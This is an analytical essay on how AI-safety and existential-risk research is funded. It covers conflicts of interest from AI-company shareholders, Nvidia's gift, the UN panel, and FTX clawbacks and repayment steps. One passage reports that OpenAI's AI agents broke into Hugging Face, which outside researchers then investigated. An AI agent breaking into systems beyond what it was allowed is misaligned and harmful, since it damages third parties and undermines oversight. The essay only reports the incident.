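The spending rate is the less certain condition. A listing lets shareholders sell but doesn't oblige them to sell or give. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said in a debate with Berger in July that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year. In that debate, Berger put the assets at roughly $400 billion. Annual giving would be $40 billion at a 10% rate, $20 billion at the 5% that American private foundations must pay out, and $6 billion at 1.5%. Halving the companies' valuations would halve all three figures. Ransohoff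 thought giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. Berger agreed that the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggested.

Donors may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Reich called these funds a scandal because donors receive their tax relief at once while the money can sit unspent for years. Berger replied that the funds paid out an average of around 20% a year. Reich accepted that the industry reports averages of 15% to 20%, but said it doesn't publish figures for each fund, so some donors may be giving nothing.

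Some of this money is likely to reach universities. Reich urged donors to support them, arguing that a university could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. FHI's unspent gift suggests that a small institute might struggle to absorb such sums as quickly.

### Whether dependence matters if nobody interferes

Critics argue that an institute that depends on the wealth of a company's shareholders can lose some of its ability to conclude that the company should face limits, without anyone behaving badly. They think this matters even if the company is currently behaving well, just as a drug company shouldn't pay for the laboratory that decides whether its drugs work, however good the drugs are.

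Anthropic employees who donate share a workplace, much of their information and a financial interest in the company's success. They are likely to see the value of research that improves a company's voluntary safety policies, and less likely to be drawn to a group that wants AI development to stop. That group would then grow more slowly, even if no one had rejected its work on the merits. The evidence on company-sponsored trials is also more relevant to donors who own part of the company than to those who don't.

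TNW adds that if AI companies lose value, the budget for examining them shrinks too, perhaps just when people most want them examined. The need for research would depend on why the value fell. If the products turned out to be weaker than investors had hoped, the danger might be smaller as well. If a serious accident caused the fall, researchers would have more to investigate with less money.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals. He also expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his. A thousand donors with different opinions offer some protection, since a few may pay for work that the others dislike. But a fall in Anthropic's shares would make them all poorer at once. Their score on the concentration index would be close to zero because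 it counts them as separate donors. An overseer can get a more accurate score by grouping donors whose wealth comes from the same company.

Berger's other reply is that the work might not exist without philanthropy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received about $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and produced a joint investigation. Berger argued that governments move too slowly to build such expertise, that official AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

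The investigation is good evidence that donor-funded researchers can examine an AI company. It is weaker evidence about the new money from AI, because most of Coefficient Giving's funds have come from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, and OpenAI had invited the investigators in. A harder test would be a group funded by Anthropic shares that called for legal limits on Anthropic. An outsider could also compare, over several years, the income of groups that recommend binding limits with the income of groups whose work informs voluntary policies. If the incomes kept pace with each other, the critics' argument would be much weaker.

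### Reich and Berger on the power of donors

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an edited record of their July debate, Reich and Berger disagreed about how much justification a donor owes the public. Reich described large-scale philanthropy as private money directed at public influence, and he thinks this exercise of power deserves scrutiny, not just gratitude. He approves of philanthropists who pay for long experiments and then ask a legislature to adopt the ones that work.

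Berger thinks a billionaire's giving is much like a small donation, because both donors are pursuing their own idea of a good world. He thought Reich's standard left too little room for individual freedom. Donors can also help people whom markets and elections neglect. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, for instance, can't vote in American elections and have little money to attract drug companies.

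Reich answered that personal expression doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies and limited accountability. In his example, Bill Gates could see a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decide to launch a trial in American schools. Other people have ideas about education too, but they can't turn them into school policy.

Berger's argument suits existential-risk research fairly well, because future generations can't vote or pay either. But unlike a malaria vaccine, research on whether to restrict AI companies might change the value of the donor's investments. Berger's defence is therefore weakest, and Reich's call for scrutiny strongest, when a shareholder in those companies pays for the research.

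Reich's practical advice was more favourable to Berger than his theory was. He said that rich people want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving is one way to do all three. (Reich was on the board of GiveWell, the charity from which Open Philanthropy separated.) Such an organisation puts professional staff between the shareholders and the researchers, which may reduce the shareholders' influence. It also controls many donors' money, so an applicant it rejects has fewer other places to apply.

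### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, $55 million before the institute's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. According to Politico, CSET still got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy in 2023. If Open Philanthropy's share was 90%, CSET's concentration index was at least 0.81, higher than any of the estimates for FHI.

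Politico treated the centre as part of a network. Open Philanthropy had also paid, through another non-profit, for fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices and federal agencies. Critics said the network drew politicians' attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licences for advanced AI. Raji thought only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could meet the requirements, so a rule presented as a safety measure would protect them from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained that lawmakers might not know about the conflicts of interest.

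CSET's spokesperson said that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present-day harms. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it was misguided to think that the organisation or its grantees were acting for financial gain. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and so help smaller ones, a claim many experts disputed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

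People who knew the industry well disagreed about which policy would make Anthropic's shareholders richer. So a reader who learns that a centre's donor owns Anthropic shares can't tell from that which conclusion would benefit the donor, or which way the centre's arguments might be biased. The shareholding is still a reason to check those arguments more carefully.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had nothing to do with CSET's founding in 2019, because the company didn't exist yet. But he already had a business link to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. The second grant to CSET came in the same year as Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Politico documented money and relationships in detail but gave no example of a CSET report altered to suit a donor.

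A related case at RAND, a large policy research organisation, involves loyalty more than money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET. That September Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That deals with the financial conflict, but a trustee also has responsibilities to the company, and RAND was recommending policy that would affect it.

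### Nvidia's gift of computing power

Nvidia's interest differs from Moskovitz's because it sells chips across the AI industry. A finding against one developer would probably do it little harm, but a finding that the whole industry should train fewer large models could cost it a lot of money. Nvidia therefore had a stake in how fast the field grows when it promised $250 million to British researchers in October 2026.

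Nvidia set aside most of the computing for the wider British research community. The rest will support work at Imperial College London and at two laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by University College London. All of the computing must be used for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Many safety researchers would agree, but others think work on capability should wait until safety catches up.

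The form of the gift may influence research more than Huang's opinions do. Running thousands of experiments on AI agents takes a great deal of computing, while studying whether governments should slow the industry down takes hardly any. Free computing therefore lowers the cost of the first kind of project but not the second. Over five years, that could move British researchers towards technical fixes even if Nvidia never expresses a preference.

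Researchers will access the computing through Nvidia's British cloud partners, so the gift may also bring those firms business and accustom scientists to Nvidia's products. Nvidia itself valued the gift at $250 million, and it may cost the company less.

The British government, which wants the country to lead in evaluating AI risks, welcomed the gift. According to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would help to ensure that future AI is safe and secure and "serves people's best interests". Carrillo reported a week after the announcement that Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit. Imperial may not have decided yet, but publishing the list once it has would let outsiders see whether any of the computing goes to work that Nvidia might not like.

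### The UN's scientific panel

The same dispute has arisen over the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess AI's opportunities and risks for governments but can't make rules. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reports that the members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who have a more direct interest in the industry than a researcher with a grant from a shareholder.

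Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel's July preliminary report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth. It hadn't published the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this wasn't evidence of capture, but noted that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. They said readers couldn't tell whether the panel had reached that emphasis by weighing the evidence or because of who its members were. Dignum disclosed having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

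In *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published by the news site Byline Times in September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose technology it was assessing. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A conflict of interest doesn't necessarily break the UN's rules, which assume that members will have some. The UN General Assembly (2025) required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep disclosing them after appointment. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and that the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, cites the panel as an example of good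 practice because the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary.

Kahl was judging how the UN chose the members, and Tucker's team was judging what a reader can find out, so both can be right. A private declaration lets officials manage a conflict of interest, but it doesn't help a government minister decide how much to trust a paragraph about OpenAI. Some other bodies disclose more. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. But the UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them.

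### What each remedy would have changed

Critics in these disputes have proposed four main remedies. The table compares what each would have done.

| Remedy | CSET at Georgetown | Nvidia's gift | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing amounts and shareholdings | Readers of its reports would have known about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. The grant sizes were already public. | A list of projects and computing hours would be new. | Amounts, conditions and members' interests would all be new. |
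| Recusal | Open Philanthropy staff with ties to AI companies could have stayed out of grant decisions. CSET would have been just as dependent. | Little, unless Nvidia's staff help to choose projects. | Members who work for AI companies could leave the drafting of passages about their employers to others. |
| Pooled funds | Other donors could have diluted Open Philanthropy's share, if any had joined. | An independent panel could allocate the computing, but Nvidia would still supply it. | No government's money would pay for a particular piece of work. |
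| Public money | CSET would have depended less on shareholders and more on the government it advises. | Researchers could buy computing from any supplier. | Three of the four named funders are already governments. |

Publishing is the easiest remedy and the only one an institute can adopt without anyone else's agreement. It would have answered the complaint about secrecy from Politico's critics, but it wouldn't have helped a CSET researcher who was afraid of losing the centre's main donor.

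Recusal works best when a specific person faces a specific decision. Kahl describes a British case that shows its limits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The programme then awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, but didn't answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but points out that advisers kept out of the final choice may still have helped to set the priorities beforehand. Donors' staff can influence a programme at the same stage.

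A pooled fund needs contributors whose wealth comes from different sources. A fund of shares from fifty Anthropic employees is no safer than a gift from one of them. Public money separates research from shareholders most thoroughly, but it brings the delays and narrow subjects that FHI met in its early years, and governments have interests of their own. Tucker and colleagues worry as much about the panel's independence from states as from industry.

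Donors can also sell their shares and pay a fixed sum in cash at the start. If a donor gives shares instead, the university should sell them as soon as it can, or its own endowment will have a stake in the company.

### A sample disclosure statement

Existing disclosures tend to be short. Asterisk, for example, ended its record of the debate by saying that it receives funding from Coefficient Giving and keeps full control of its editing. That is more than many publications would offer, but it leaves out the amount. An institute with one dominant donor could print something fuller on every report about an AI company. All the names and figures in this example are invented:

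> The Institute will receive £2.4 million between 2025 and 2027, about 60% of its income, from the Example Foundation, whose money comes from A. Donor. A. Donor held shares in Company X worth between £100 million and £250 million on 1 October 2026 and has promised the proceeds from selling them to the Foundation. A rise in Company X's share price could therefore increase the Institute's future income. This report assesses Company X's models. The Foundation did not choose the subject, see a draft or approve the conclusions, and the Institute has already received its full grant for 2026 and 2027. One author, B. Researcher, worked for Company X until March 2025, owns no shares in it and did not write the chapter on its safety policy. No other author has worked for or invested in an AI company. The Institute publishes its gift agreements on its website and will correct this statement there within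 30 days of any change.

The ranges protect some of the donor's privacy while still showing whether the stake is trivial. Donors are most likely to want the sentence about future income removed, since it suggests a motive that neither side may have. It should stay, because a reader who sees only the shareholding may not realise that the institute also has an interest in the share price.

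## What to do when a donor is disgraced

In early 2022, existential-risk research gained a large new donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was worth $26 billion at his peak and planned to give his fortune away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. After the bankruptcy, institutes that had accepted his money in good faith had to work out whether they could keep it.

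### What the Future Fund gave and promised

FTX funded this work mainly through the Future Fund, which it launched in February 2022 and which planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) used archived copies of the fund's website to count $132 million across 262 grants and investments by June 2022. More than $13 million of that went to university projects. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, had each won more than $100,000. The fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022).

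*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats a New York Times figure of more than $530 million, given or promised to over 70 organisations connected with AI. That is over three times what the Future Fund said it had awarded, so the figure presumably includes FTX's investments in companies.

Much of the promised money never arrived. As FTX was collapsing, the fund's staff resigned in a letter that MacAskill also signed. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the staff expected the fund to default on many of its committed grants. A person familiar with the fund put the unpaid promises at about $90 million, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*.

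Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had approved but not paid. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, and left the next day. Larger organisations with staged grants fared better. The news organisation ProPublica was due instalments from another Bankman-Fried charity in April 2023 and April 2024. When it learned that these were on hold, its managers told staff that they would pay for the work from other sources.

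FHI suffered from its association with Bankman-Fried. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022, every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. Toby Ord was one of the few reluctant to get involved. The faculty's ban on fundraising, which FHI resented, may have spared the institute a large FTX grant that it would later have had to return.

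### How a clawback works

A clawback is a legal demand that a recipient return money because the giver was insolvent or had obtained it by fraud. When an American company goes bankrupt, the people running the bankruptcy divide its remaining property, called the estate, among its creditors. They can also undo some of the company's earlier payments and add that money to the estate. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), a post by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, describes the two main ways of doing this.

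A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, which for FTX meant from about 11 August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest, so it is a poor fit for gifts, because the donor may not have owed the recipient anything. The counsel expected the estate to ask for such grants back. A reader who had spoken to lawyers understood that these claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, since a demand letter costs the estate very little to send, even for a weak claim.

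A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years, or up to six under some state laws, and the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The bankrupt company's estate can win by showing either that the company meant to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and got less than fair value for its money. The second test is the greater risk for research institutes, because a donor gets nothing in exchange for a gift. In a lawsuit against a rival exchange, FTX's estate argued that the company was insolvent by early 2021, as White reports in *Not just one bad apple*. If so, FTX was already insolvent when it made every one of the Future Fund's grants.

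A payment for services is much harder to recover than a gift, because someone who gave fair value in good faith can normally keep the money. A caterer paid $5,000 to feed a conference has supplied $5,000 worth of food, and a researcher has earned her salary by working. An institute that received a gift usually acted in good faith but gave no fair value in return, so its good faith doesn't protect it.

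Grantees looked for a way to avoid this. One reader of the counsel's post thought that charitable work, however valuable, adds nothing to what creditors can recover. Another answered that courts tend to presume that companies act rationally, so FTX must have gained something from its grants, perhaps a better reputation. This defence would embarrass a research institute, which would have to argue that it gave a fraudster a better reputation in exchange for the money.

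As the gift's legal recipient, the host university would normally face the estate's claim, and it may have to repay money that the institute has already spent. A university outside the United States also needs advice on whether an American court's order would bind it, and on its own country's insolvency law.

### Estimating what an institute owes

Suppose a donor files for bankruptcy in the United States on 1 December 2026. An institute has received three instalments of $400,000 from the donor and has $600,000 unspent.

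| Instalment received | Time before the filing | Risk of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | 33 months | Outside the two-year limit, but some state laws could reach it |
| 1 March 2026 | 9 months | Within the two-year limit |
| 1 October 2026 | 2 months | Within the two-year limit, and perhaps the 90-day one |

The institute may be asked to repay more than the $600,000 it has left, because the claim is for the money it received. The demand will probably cover the second and third instalments, which total $800,000, or $200,000 more than the institute holds. If state law also allows a claim for the first instalment, the demand rises to $1.2 million and the shortfall to $600,000.

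Suppose an institute has $600,000, and its lawyer sees a 50% chance of having to repay $800,000, a 10% chance of $1.2 million and a 40% chance of nothing. The institute should freeze the whole $600,000 and start looking for another $200,000, because there is a 60% chance that the bill will exceed its balance. Budgeting only for the average repayment, $520,000, would leave it short in those cases.

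### What FTX's grantees repaid

Effective Ventures repaid the most of any charity whose settlement is well documented. It consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. According to its *EV updates*, they paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Baird (2024) reported the settlement in January of that year. The money came either from FTX's own gifts or from donors who had agreed to this use, so later donors could be sure they weren't paying FTX's creditors.

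The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives the British charity's repayment as $4,246,503. In *habryka's quick takes*, Oliver Habryka at first thought this contradicted the larger sum of about $26.8 million, but the two figures agree if the American charity paid the other $22.54 million. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, which suggests that the age of a gift matters in negotiation.

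The Charity Commission also opened an inquiry into the British charity, because one of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The inquiry closed in May 2024. In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) stressed that the Commission had found no wrongdoing and that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". That was fair, but the Commission also found that the charity hadn't required trustees to declare conflicts of interest on joining until October 2022, a month before the collapse. A law firm's separate investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the charity didn't publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It decided to turn its projects into independent organisations.

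Stanford is the clearest university case. In September 2023 the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford professors, alleging that his father had helped direct at least $5.5 million to the university. The complaint quotes a Stanford employee who asked whether to record one gift as "directed by the Bankman-Fried family" (Fortune, 2023). The university said that the money was largely for research on pandemics and how to prevent them. Within a day of the lawsuit becoming public, *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts* (Pollard and Randles, 2023) reported that the university would give everything back. Stanford could repay $5.5 million without closing anything, but a small charity might not have survived doing so.

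Among the existential-risk groups, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, returned its $1.25 million from FTX in 2024, minus its legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports CHAI, announced that it had returned all its FTX money after settlement talks. Other recipients resisted for longer. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to let it demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, about $6.5 million that FTX had paid it between May and September 2022, within the two-year limit.

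By May 2024 the FTX estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them. Molly, a lawyer at Open Philanthropy, quotes these figures from a court-appointed examiner in *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures returned about 38% of the recovered money. The estate's lawyers judged the smallest donations not worth pursuing, though Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters.

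The FTX estate then sued a non-profit in Berkeley, according to *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (Lever, 2024). In July, the non-profit asked the court to dismiss the case as "fatally flawed". That November, as the two-year deadline for suing approached, the estate filed about 30 more suits over political donations, charitable gifts and other payments (Keely, 2024, *FTX Targets Scaramucci, PACs, Law Firm In Wave Of Suits*). One sought $571,000 from Spartz Philanthropies, which also used the name Nonlinear.

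Most grantees are now safe from lawsuits by the FTX estate. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate can no longer sue a recipient unless it did so before the deadline or the recipient signed an agreement to extend it. Some disputes continue. In January 2026 the estate lost a case over a former employee's donation of $650,000 of his bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that works on vaccines. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reports that the estate appealed.

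### The steps, in order

An institute that learns its donor may be a fraudster should first stop spending the donor's money. *Clawbacks*, a forum post written in the days after FTX collapsed, gave FTX's grantees this advice. The institute should move what remains into a separate account and pay its staff from reserves or other grants. Anyone with ties to the donor should leave the discussions, as two trustees did at Effective Ventures. In Britain, an institute that handles money it suspects is criminal can commit an offence, even if it is only sending the money back. Effective Ventures' British charity set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 and obtained clearance, known as a "defence against money laundering", from the National Crime Agency.

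The institute then needs the gift agreement and the bank records. These show which legal entity paid, on what dates, and whether the donor made a binding promise to give more. The payer may not be the entity the institute expected. 1Day Sooner received a $25,000 Future Fund grant from a company called North Dimension, one of more than 130 in the FTX bankruptcy. If the donor made a binding promise, the institute may be a creditor for the unpaid part.

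The next step is to consult a lawyer who specialises in bankruptcy. When FTX asked recipients in February 2023 to return money by the end of the month, Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Reuters that many would "sit tight for now". Waiting was reasonable when nobody knew what the estate would pursue, but it can also go wrong. One grantee spent months interviewing lawyers, who all advised against replying yet, and later thought staying silent had been a mistake. Once the estate sues, a recipient typically has 30 days to respond, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2024).

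An institute that decides to repay should get a written release from further claims in exchange, or the estate could demand more later. It should also ask whether repaying would make it a creditor. Some grantees thought it might, and that they could then recover part of the money, but a release may waive that right.

The institute should tell staff before the public, including which jobs depend on the donor and how long it can cover them. A public statement can be short. The Alignment Research Center took only a few sentences to give the amount, say that it had set the money aside and explain why it meant to return it. The statement should leave out legal arguments, since Molly warned grantees to assume that the estate's lawyers would read whatever they posted. A charity must also tell its regulator. Effective Ventures reported to the Charity Commission eight days after the bankruptcy.

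The institute should wait until then to decide whether to return, redirect or keep the money. The Alignment Research Center thought its grant belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers and creditors. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it called returning the grant an easy decision because it hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent their grants on work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

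The moral case for returning FTX money weakened with time. By May 2024 the estate expected to pay the vast majority of customers about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). Those claims were valued at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so the payout was less generous than it sounds. But hedge funds had also bought many claims for a few cents on the dollar, so some of the money went to traders who had never lost anything to Bankman-Fried. In its statement, ARC had said it might change its mind if customers recovered their losses, but it returned the grant anyway.

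Giving the money to another charity makes sense when the disgraced donor is still solvent, as Epstein was, because a refund would go to the wrongdoer. It is the worst choice when the donor is insolvent, because the bankruptcy estate could still demand the money and the institute would pay twice. Keeping the money is defensible if a lawyer sees no remaining claim on it, the institute has spent it on the promised work, and the institute says so publicly.

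### Whether checks in early 2022 could have caught FTX

Two organisations turned down grants from FTX's Future Fund. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million while it was carrying out its checks. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on biological weapons. Neither would tell Bloomberg why, so it is unclear whether they suspected fraud or disliked the terms.

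Ridge Barker, a lawyer at the firm Withers, thought non-profits and academics couldn't have found the fraud at FTX. Major investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had far more resources and made extensive checks, but still invested. A university that asked for accounts would have learned that FTX had an auditor. That auditor has since agreed to pay about $11.8 million to settle customers' claims, and FTX's former law firm $54 million, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026). The law firm denied wrongdoing.

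Barker is probably right about the fraud, but a careful university could have found other reasons for caution. Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on a young company in a barely regulated industry. The founder of one lender to such companies testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that lenders mostly worked from unaudited balance sheets. Recipients should have asked questions when a payment came from a company they had never heard of, when a donor's adviser sat on their board, or when a donor's parents were on their faculty.

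This would have justified treating Bankman-Fried's money as unreliable, though not accusing him of a crime, and most universities would reasonably have taken it. A host university could have refused to enrol a student before the grant had been paid, or held back part of each instalment for two years. Holding money back slows research, and few recipients would have done it with a widely admired donor. The question is pressing again. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a movement still reckoning with Bankman-Fried as it awaits new money from AI.

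### Elon Musk and the closure of FHI

A donor can become a burden without going bankrupt or breaking the law. When Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, The Oxford Times began its report by saying that the institute had received funding from Elon Musk. It also mentioned a £1 million grant from 2015, part of which went to FHI, but did not mention Open Philanthropy, by far FHI's largest funder. Musk's money, which came through the Future of Life Institute, made up about £1 million, or 5%, of FHI's £22 million listed income between 2005 and 2018.

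When Musk gave the money, he was a widely admired entrepreneur, and Oxford put his name in the headline of its announcement. By 2024 he was a much more divisive figure, and Ough calls his enthusiasm a "reputational hazard" for FHI. There is no sign that this contributed to the institute's closure, which had other causes.

FHI could do little by then. It had probably spent the money years earlier, and repaying it would have taken funds from current research to make a point about a man who had done nothing wrong in donating. An institute can prepare for this by publishing each donor's share of its income every year, so that a reporter can see that a famous donor provides, say, only a twentieth of it. Universities could also be slower to advertise famous donors, though their press offices seldom turn down publicity.

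### The Future of Life Institute's Swedish grant

Coverage of a dispute over the Future of Life Institute also led with Musk's name. In January 2023 VICE World News reported that the institute, which had received millions of dollars from Musk, had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish far-right news site. The site had published antisemitic articles and supported a neo-Nazi group. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation, had found the offer letter through a public records request. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that Musk played no part in choosing grants and that none of his money would have gone to the site.

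The Future of Life Institute had not paid the grant. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) explains that the institute sent a letter of intent in August 2022, carried out further checks and rejected the proposal in November, about a month before any journalist asked about it. By the institute's account, the letter was the fourth of seven steps and wasn't binding. Critics pointed out that the letter described the grant as approved and promised payment once the foundation had registered, without mentioning further checks.

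Tegmark said that the site played down its extremism and that he had doubted such labels because people now use them so freely. That is a weak excuse from a Swede whose brother had written for the site. The brother's involvement also raised suspicions of favouritism. The institute denied this, saying that he had written unpaid and that the proposal included no money for him. The rejection in November is good evidence that the institute didn't knowingly want to fund extremists, but it doesn't explain why the institute made the most basic check only after its promise.

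The delay in explaining did further damage. When Expo asked about the grant on 15 December, the institute replied the same day that it would not fund the project, but did not explain further. Expo published on 13 January, Tegmark made a first public response the next day, and the full statement followed on the 18th. Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote and two other leaders were away, which explains some of the delay. A timeline in the discussion of *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* shows that critics were also very quick to assume the worst, with one accusing the institute of stonewalling within about a day of the article. If the institute had written a short note in November recording what the checks had found and why it had rejected the proposal, any colleague could have answered Expo in full.

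Researchers who held the institute's grants had nothing to return, because their money hadn't come from the Swedish site or from any crime. They still had reason to ask how the institute chose its grantees, since its name appeared beside theirs. The institute promised to look more closely at organisations it didn't know well before advancing an application.
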